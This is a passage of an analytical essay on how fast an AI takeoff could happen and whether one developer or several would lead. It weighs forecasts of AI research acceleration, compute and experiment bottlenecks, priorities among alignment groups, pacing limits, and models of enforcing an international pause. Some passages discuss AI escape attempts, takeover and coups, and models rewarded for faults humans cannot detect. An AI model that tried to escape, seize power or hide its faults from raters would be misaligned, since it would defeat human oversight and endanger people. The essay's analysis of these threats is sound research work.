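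The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. But METR does not work for Anthropic, and it was free to state its main conclusions.

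Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. Better software and more training compute both improve AI. If each supplied half of the old progress and compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to triple for the total to double.
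2. Software research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor (3²).
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more.

Cotra uses somewhat wider ranges and estimates a speed-up of about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Self-reports are often too high, and Cotra says her own figure could be much too high or much too low, so the agreement may be partly luck.

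Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached it.

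Direct tests of what AI can do by itself are reaching their limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete become unreliable above 16 hours, because METR's current tasks are too easy for the strongest models.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* was an early, detailed forecast of a fast takeoff, divides the path to superintelligence into stages. An automated coder could replace a company's whole programming staff. A superhuman AI researcher could also replace its human researchers, including those with the best judgment about which experiments to run. Superintelligence comes later, when AI surpasses the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

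In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His estimates still left a 40% chance that the step would take three years or more.

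METR's findings then changed the group's views sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That would leave less than about a year between the two, so they think a fast takeoff is fairly likely.

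Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, is a useful contrast. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and Kwa made its assumptions deliberately conservative. AI can approach full automation of research but never reach it, and people remain the bottleneck on whatever is left. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, research labor is multiplied by

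1 / (1 − f).

Automating half of the work doubles research output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. Even in this cautious model, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Kwa published the model in February and assumed that AI was automating 25 to 50% of the work in January, which at most doubles research labor. If Cotra's tenfold estimate for the autumn is even roughly right, the model's forecast of 2032 is probably too late. But Kwa says the model predicts only when research becomes automated, which people often confuse with how fast AI improves afterwards. Research could become automated in 2027 and then take five years to produce superintelligence, or become automated in 2032 and take five months.

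Most of the November forecasts in the next table are also mainly about dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the views of Kokotajlo and Erdil, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to the AI Futures Project.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | over 50% |
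| Erdil | The same | about 20% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | about 33% |

Erdil is the most skeptical of these four, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Patel notes that even Erdil and Kokotajlo agree the odds are high enough that a plan is necessary.

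These forecasts also change a great deal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. In November, the group concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

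Other experts were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the signs were visible months earlier and that some people are now overreacting. After misses this large, the difference between a forecast of an eight-month takeoff and one of two years deserves little weight.

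### Chips and experiments

Automated researchers will still need chips to test their ideas, and how much this slows them down is one of the main disagreements about an intelligence explosion. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, researchers guessed that they would progress 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, having less computing power slows research, but much less than proportionally. The researchers had never worked under that constraint, though, and a company with a thousand times as many researchers per chip would be even further from anyone's experience.

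METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best direct evidence available, but as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

Training also takes time. A better algorithm often helps only after a developer has used it to train a new model, which currently takes about three months. Developers could use some of their gains to shorten training runs, and Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held when they allowed for this. Training time is still a strong reason to doubt a takeoff of a few days. For a takeoff that fast, either the important improvements would have to work without a large training run, or training runs would first have to become dozens of times shorter.

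Experiments in the physical world are slower still. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a November 2026 paper by Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer, models research as a search through a pool of ideas, most of which don't work. An intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test next but can't make the test itself any faster. If *b* is the chance that the agent spots the best idea and *q* is the share of ideas in the pool that work, each test succeeds with probability

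b + (1 − b)q.

Suppose one idea in ten works. A superintelligence with *b* = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests, and an ordinary researcher with *b* = 0.1 succeeds in 19%. To make 100 discoveries, the superintelligence needs about 110 tests and the researcher about 526. If each test takes three days, the superintelligence finishes in 11 months and the researcher in more than four years. If each test takes a minute, the superintelligence finishes in less than two hours and the researcher in about nine. The superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast in both cases, but its progress would look like an explosion only with the one-minute tests.

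Its advantage can't exceed the ratio of the two values of *b*, which is nine here, no matter how rare good ideas are. When good ideas are common, the advantage nearly disappears, because even an agent that picks at random soon finds one. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were fast and digital.

The ceiling comes from the model's definition of intelligence rather than from measurements of any real AI. A superintelligence might also think of ideas outside the pool, design one test that answers many questions, or run many tests at once. Slow tests would still limit progress, though less than the model suggests, because some experiments can't be sped up, such as monitoring a drug's safety for a year.

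Most AI research happens on computers, and Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go very fast. So slow experiments delay weapons, factories and medicines more than they delay better software. AI could go from human level to far beyond it in under a year, then need several more years to gain much of its physical power. Large training runs are a partial exception, because they are digital but take as long as many laboratory experiments.

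### How close are the developers?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. The best models with public weights come from China.

It is hard to tell how far Chinese models are behind American ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. The real gap may be larger, because a four-month gap would have given China a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by August, and it did not appear to have one.

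Such comparisons use released models, while the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that matches the public version on the day of release is already three months behind. Mowshowitz explains that the acceleration at Anthropic is also clearer when analysts include its internal models. Outsiders could therefore think the developers were equally advanced while one was increasing its lead.

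Whether one pulls away depends mostly on whether the others speed up too. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles. If the rival's pace doubles at the same moment, it can reach the leader's current level in six weeks. If its pace stays the same for a year, it will then need another 15 months to get to where the leader is by then.

There is little evidence on this. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 2 to about 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. That might mean the others have sped up less, or only that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of data.

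Revenue could widen the gap, because it buys chips, which let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers. Todd finds that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. An explosion driven by software would favor whoever had the most chips at the start, because there would be little time to build more.

Theft and copying, by contrast, could help rivals catch up. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. Christiano shares this worry and wants companies to secure both before they improve their algorithms further. A rival that stole a model would mostly catch up in software, but it would still be short of chips. With a tenth as many chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so the leader might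 pull ahead again.

### Which combinations fit?

The next table compares the possible combinations of speed and polarity with the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Takeoff | One developer far ahead | Several developers close together |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Little support: training runs and experiments take too long | Little support, for the same reason |
| Several months to a year | Plausible if the leader's acceleration isn't shared or it has far more chips | Plausible if rivals speed up too, or steal what they lack |
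| One to several years | Possible, for example through a secret state project, but there is no public sign of one | Plausible, and closest to how AI has developed so far |
| Decades | Hard to reconcile with the pace of 2026, unless progress hits a wall or governments stop it | The same |

The evidence against the top and bottom rows is much stronger than the evidence for choosing between the middle two. One of the middle rows is a fast takeoff and the other is a slow one, so the forecasts don't settle which of the two people should plan for. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year and another 30% to one lasting between one and three years, and the news since then has favored the shorter range.

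Polarity is even more uncertain, because today's small gaps between developers are evidence about how a takeoff would start, but not about how it would end. A three-month lead matters little in a two-year takeoff but covers most of a four-month one. A faster takeoff would therefore make a single leader more likely, but how much more depends on whether the leader can use its advantage before the others catch up.

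## How do views about takeoff change where people put effort?

People who expect a fast takeoff with one leader have traditionally put technical alignment first, while those who expect a slow takeoff with many developers have spread their effort more widely. This pattern is weaker than it used to be, as several groups that expect very fast progress now spend much of their time trying to slow it down.

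### Two lists from 2021

In 2021 Addison, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what people should do in a slow takeoff with many developers. Addison had believed for years in a fast takeoff with one winner. By then Addison was at least half-persuaded of the slower scenario, but had much less idea how to act on it.

In a fast takeoff, Addison wanted the top AI labs to care about safety, so that they would use the best alignment research available when they came close to human-level AI. Addison also wanted researchers to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because they would get only one try. Addison was less certain that governments should care about safety too, in case they nationalized the labs, but didn't want anyone to make AI sound so powerful that governments rushed to nationalize them.

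In a slow takeoff, labs would have growing commercial reasons to ignore safety. A rigorous solution to alignment seemed less necessary to Addison in this case, and alignment seemed less likely to be what failed. Addison worried more about governments that served rich private interests or couldn't function amid AI propaganda, and most of all about developers cutting corners on safety to keep up with one another.

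Byrnes, who said he worked on alignment, replied that alignment research was a top priority whether takeoff was fast or slow. He argued that a slow takeoff helps only if it lasts long enough for people to solve alignment and then persuade every developer to use the solution. He thought a century would be enough. Ten years might be enough if the solution was simple, cheap and easy to recognize, and if somebody found it immediately.

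Early research can also affect which kind of AI people build. Byrnes counted about a dozen research programs aimed at human-level AI. If alignment researchers showed that one was much safer than another, developers would be far more willing to switch while both were still theoretical than after someone had published working code.

Byrnes's other argument concerned the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to make AI safe. If one developer will win, some will accept the tax and others won't, so a low tax makes it more likely that a careful developer wins. If many developers will survive, all of them have to accept it. He thought they might all accept 1% more training time, but were unlikely to accept a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of tests. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of accepting the tax, there is about a 60% chance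 that they all do. If each has a 70% chance, that falls to about 3%.

Addison had always thought technical work was among the top priorities, but still thought it should shift from the mathematics of idealized agents to the neural networks that companies build. Addison also still expected competition between developers to be a harder problem if takeoff was slow. Byrnes's reply doesn't contradict these views, because in the product model alignment can be well worth improving while several other conditions are just as worth improving.

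### What will companies do anyway?

Takeoff speed can change an alignment researcher's job even if alignment stays the priority, as Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already fear a catastrophe will do most of the research. They can choose a technical problem and try to solve it, as other scientists do. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI misbehaves first, and companies assign many people to work on the problems. Early researchers should then look for problems that this much larger effort will neglect, so they need to predict which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

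Shlegeris's example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He had come to think that companies would try simple versions of such methods on their own, and that the researchers who proposed them had mainly worked out how much an obvious idea could achieve. He later wrote that the point about takeoff speed still explained many disagreements in AI safety.

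John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that many problems would appear early in a slow takeoff but doubted that people would see them. When human ratings guide training, a model earns reward for answers that people approve of, including answers with faults they can't detect. Companies fix the faults that customers complain about, so the best-looking products will be the ones whose faults nobody notices. Wentworth compared this to Facebook, which changed its news feed after users complained that it favored clickbait. The company had no reason to fix any harm that users didn't notice or didn't blame on the feed.

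Shlegeris answered that users would notice slightly misaligned systems, and that small catastrophes would make the larger danger clearer. Developers changed their procedures after the failures of 2026, which supports his view. But these incidents include only the faults people found, so they are poor evidence of how many remain hidden.

Wentworth's objection also fits Shlegeris's advice quite well. If companies fix what customers can see, they will neglect hidden faults, so early researchers should work on those. Wentworth and Shlegeris still disagree about how valuable the companies' own work will be. One commenter was more pessimistic than either, and imagined a self-driving car with 1,001 separate patches. The car drives well most of the time, but nobody learns from the patches how to align anything else.

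### What the groups do now

Current groups don't sort neatly into Addison's two lists. The table compares what they assume with what they do.

| Group | Main assumption | Main work | Condition it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Present methods will fail on superintelligence, whatever the speed | Warning the public, seeking a worldwide halt | Coordination, to gain time for alignment |
| Redwood Research | People can get useful work from AI near human level before they can fully trust it | Catching AI that tries to escape, changing what companies do | Alignment |
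| Forethought | A very fast transition raises many problems, and some can't wait | Research on coups and other early decisions | Shared power |
| AI Futures Project | Takeoff will probably be fast unless people slow it | Forecasts, plans for a verified slowdown | Coordination |
| Company programs for defenders | Strong AI will soon spread to many people | Giving defenders early access | Defense |

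MIRI holds the clearest one-bottleneck view, yet it works mostly for a halt. People who don't share this view may also want a halt because they fear coups or war.

The AI Futures Project has moved in a similar direction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and visit data centers throughout the pause.

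Shlegeris collaborates with the AI Futures Project and shares many of its beliefs, but he thinks people can reduce the risk substantially by changing companies' behavior, without relying much on governments. Part of his plan is to catch AI systems trying to escape and publicize the attempts. A takeoff of days would be too fast for this, because it would allow neither a period when AI is capable enough to try but weak enough to get caught, nor time for others to react to the news. A commenter who favors MIRI's strategy objected that even if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all became very cautious, other companies might not.

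Work on defense assumes that several actors will have strong AI. OpenAI expects advanced capabilities to spread beyond a few laboratories, including through open models, and describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders. In a separate announcement, OpenAI calls for a balance of power in which no small group dominates and no malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. These aims partly conflict, because wider access to strong AI makes domination harder but gives more people the means to attack. OpenAI also earns money from wide access, which is a reason to examine how it balances the two aims.

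Researchers have given some attention to cooperation between AI systems for years. Someone who answered Addison's question pointed to work on multi-agent systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and to an interview with Critch, which Addison said was exactly what they were looking for.

### Does takeoff cause the disagreement?

Views about takeoff might cause people's priorities, or they might be a proxy for something else, such as how hard people think alignment is. *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025) provides some evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They classified each premise as a fact, forecast, causal belief, definition or value. Then they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for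 premises that couldn't both be true.

Forecasts made up 11% of the premises in these pairs but 26% of the root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Causal beliefs made up 29% of premises and 40% of root disagreements, while facts made up 39% of premises and 19% of root disagreements. Values made up only 11% of root disagreements.

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, considers the danger from AI manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. One of their root disagreements is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements follow from it. They also disagree about whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Their dispute is therefore largely about takeoff speed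 and the defense condition.

The pattern is less clear across all the guests. The most common pessimistic story was that a misaligned superintelligence would have goals that leave no place for people, a claim about alignment rather than speed. The most common optimistic one was that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people gave in public, which may differ from the reasoning that formed their opinions. Their method can identify where two arguments conflict, but not which belief came first.

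A better test is to fix the takeoff and see whether people still disagree. Suppose humanity stopped for ten years with AI at about human level and used it to work on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris understands Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would still be doomed, and he disagrees. The commenter who favors MIRI thought Yudkowsky would give noticeably better odds but still bet on failure, because companies wouldn't do the work that long-term control requires and aren't pursuing the philosophical work that part of the problem needs. On either account, the two men expect very different outcomes from the same slow takeoff, so their disagreement about alignment can't come from speed alone. Speed still matters, since Shlegeris's list of his differences with MIRI begins with those that follow largely from takeoff speed.

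The two beliefs may also share a cause. Someone who thinks intelligence has thresholds, like the one between chimpanzees and people, will expect sudden gains in ability and will also expect safety methods that worked below a threshold to fail above it. Evidence against thresholds should then make that person less confident in a fast takeoff and more hopeful about alignment.

Takeoff speed probably explains more of the gap between people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't. Cotra argues that many skeptics now expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. She asks how many years of ordinary technological progress each calendar year will bring once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, one country could probably dominate the rest. If AI only keeps research going at its old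 pace, there is hardly a takeoff to worry about. People who do expect a takeoff seem to be divided at least as much by how hard they think alignment is as by how fast they think takeoff will be.

### Choosing without knowing the takeoff

Someone deciding between alignment and defense doesn't have to know which takeoff will happen. The invented numbers from the first section show how the choice depends on the odds. In the fast, unipolar case, a step of 0.1 gained 0.0729 on alignment and 0.0162 on defense. In the slow, multipolar case, it gained 0.0252 and 0.0294. If *p* is the chance of the fast case and the slow case is the only alternative, alignment is the better choice when

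0.0729p + 0.0252(1 − p) > 0.0162p + 0.0294(1 − p).

This holds if *p* is above about 7%. The threshold is so low because choosing the wrong work loses much more in the fast case. Someone who works on defense in the fast case gives up 0.0567, which is 13.5 times the 0.0042 they would give up by working on alignment in the slow case.

The example so far assumes that effort is equally productive in both cases. A fast takeoff might leave little time to hire people, run experiments or persuade anyone. If the same effort achieves a tenth as much in a fast takeoff, the loss from wrongly choosing defense falls from 0.0567 to 0.00567, and the threshold rises to about 43%. The table also shows what happens if defense is weaker than the first section assumed.

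| Assumptions | Alignment is better if the chance of the fast case is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7% |
| Effort achieves a tenth as much in the fast case | 43% |
| In the slow case, alignment has a 0.9 chance and defense only 0.3 | 31% |
| Both changes | 82% |

Lifland gives a 30% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. If half of such takeoffs had a single leader, *p* would be 15%, and alignment would be the better choice only in the first row. A better forecast of takeoff speed would therefore be less useful here than knowing how much the work can achieve in each case, or how weak the world's defenses are.

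The example also assumes that a fast takeoff reduces the effect of both kinds of work equally. It may hurt alignment research more, by taking away the weaker systems on which researchers could practice. If alignment work became a tenth as productive in the fast case while defense work kept its full effect, a step on defense would gain more there too (0.0162 against 0.0073), so defense would be better at any value of *p*. The example also leaves out fast takeoffs with several leaders, slow ones with a single leader, and the number of people already working on each problem. The thousandth researcher in a field usually adds less than the tenth, so society should divide its effort even if alignment is the better choice for the next person in this example.

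The example also leaves out how good the future would be if things went well. Two Forethought researchers tried to include this in a rough comparison of three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. One estimated that preventing an AI takeover was worth about 30% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, and the other put the difference at about 50%. By these estimates, concentrating on the 2027 case makes sense only if the work would reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 one.

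They thought it plausible that experienced researchers who could start immediately would meet that test, partly because the field currently has close ties to the leading companies. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a short time. The comparison is between dates, though the researchers expect AI that arrives later to take off more slowly. Their absolute estimates of the future's value for 2027 differed about fivefold, so even the ratios are rough.

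### Limits on how capable AI may become

The calculation treats the chance of a fast takeoff as fixed, but people could change that chance. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In November, he proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies could use to set shared safety standards.

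Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of ten means the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to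 set that limit, who would check that labs obeyed or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

A limit based on perplexity has a serious weakness, because models also learn a great deal after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which split text into pieces differently and use different data. But a limit on computing power alone would miss better methods that let a company do more with the same chips, while perplexity reflects some of that improvement.

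Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit, and noted that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's concerns. The first is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that labs held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump as soon as the limit rose, which would make takeoff less continuous.

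The companies agree on more than it might seem from this exchange. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing AI development. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay contains a five-part plan for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken alone.

Another approach limits how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and publish a breakdown every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without the limit and 20% with it, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They think a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

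The rule needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily evade. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything a company does would be simplest but would leave no exemption for safety research.

A fixed cap on research's share of computing power would also slow progress less than it might seem. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of progress, and that the total supply doubles every six months. On these assumptions, cutting the share from 66% to 20% would reduce the pace by about 45% at first. After about ten months, 20% of the supply would equal the original 66%, so the cap would have to tighten over time to keep progress below its original pace.

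### How long could an agreement last?

A slowdown in one country lets others catch up. In Gan's example, one country leads another by six months. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken.

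A longer pause needs both countries, and each must believe it could catch the other cheating in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheater gets if the other side discovers the cheating in time. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

so *q* has to be at least about 32%. Discovery is timely only if it comes before the cheater catches up, and that period shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project started later would move faster. Inspectors then have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance, which costs more.

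| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In the example, monitoring that finds cheating in 18 months on average costs as much as the countries gain by cooperating instead of racing. They wouldn't pay for faster monitoring, so the agreement stops being worth keeping at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. At the original cost, shared commitments to safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5. All of these agreements would end well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. By the model's logic, an agreement that also stopped the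 growth of computing power would keep the time available to discover cheating from shrinking.

Close rivals would find it harder to agree to a pause. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would require more monitoring than the countries in the example would pay for, even on the first day. A pause is therefore hardest to enforce in the multipolar situation where coordination matters most.

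The payoffs are invented, and the model assumes that a temporary lead in AI is enough to win. That assumption is doubtful even in Gan's example. A follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but after restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI better than any human expert. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive.

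The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens when one country finishes its takeoff. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if both pause for two years, provided the first to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Otherwise, the follower completes its takeoff with less safety knowledge, and the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with the pause. So the leader would still need a strong defense or something like a pivotal act.

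### Which conditions would a slower takeoff ease?

Slowing down would probably help alignment most. One reason, given in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, is that researchers will probably need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Slower, steady progress suits this better than a pause followed by a sprint. During a full pause, researchers can study the systems they have but can't test their methods on slightly stronger ones. If chips keep piling up during the pause, researchers will also have less time with each new generation after it ends.

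Slowing down could help or hurt defense. Software teams would have more time to repair flaws, and factories would have more time to make vaccines and air filters. But if the leader slows down while others continue, more people will soon have AI as strong as the leader's. In Gan's model, some domestic rules reduce the danger from the leader's AI but increase the danger to the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of ability.

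A slower takeoff would help coordination by giving governments more time to negotiate and set up inspections, but they would also have longer to sabotage one another's projects or go to war. The Forethought researchers think conflict between great powers may be especially likely just before superintelligence, so each extra year in that period adds some risk.

A slower takeoff could make it easier or harder to keep power shared. One researcher considered futures in which the United States comes to dominate the world, and put the chance of a coup there at 22% if AI research is fully automated in 2027 and 10% if this happens in 2035, partly because takeoff would be slower in the later case. The same researcher thought the delay would raise China's chance of dominating from about 10% to 30%, and considered extreme concentration of power more likely if China dominated. A slow takeoff would also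 give companies and governments more years to stop depending on people, though voters would have more elections in which to respond.

How AI development is slowed also matters. Dean and Larsen propose limiting research while still letting companies sell their models, which would give many people access to AI close to the best that exists. If a rule delayed only public release, developers could keep improving their models in private, and the gap between them and everyone else would grow.
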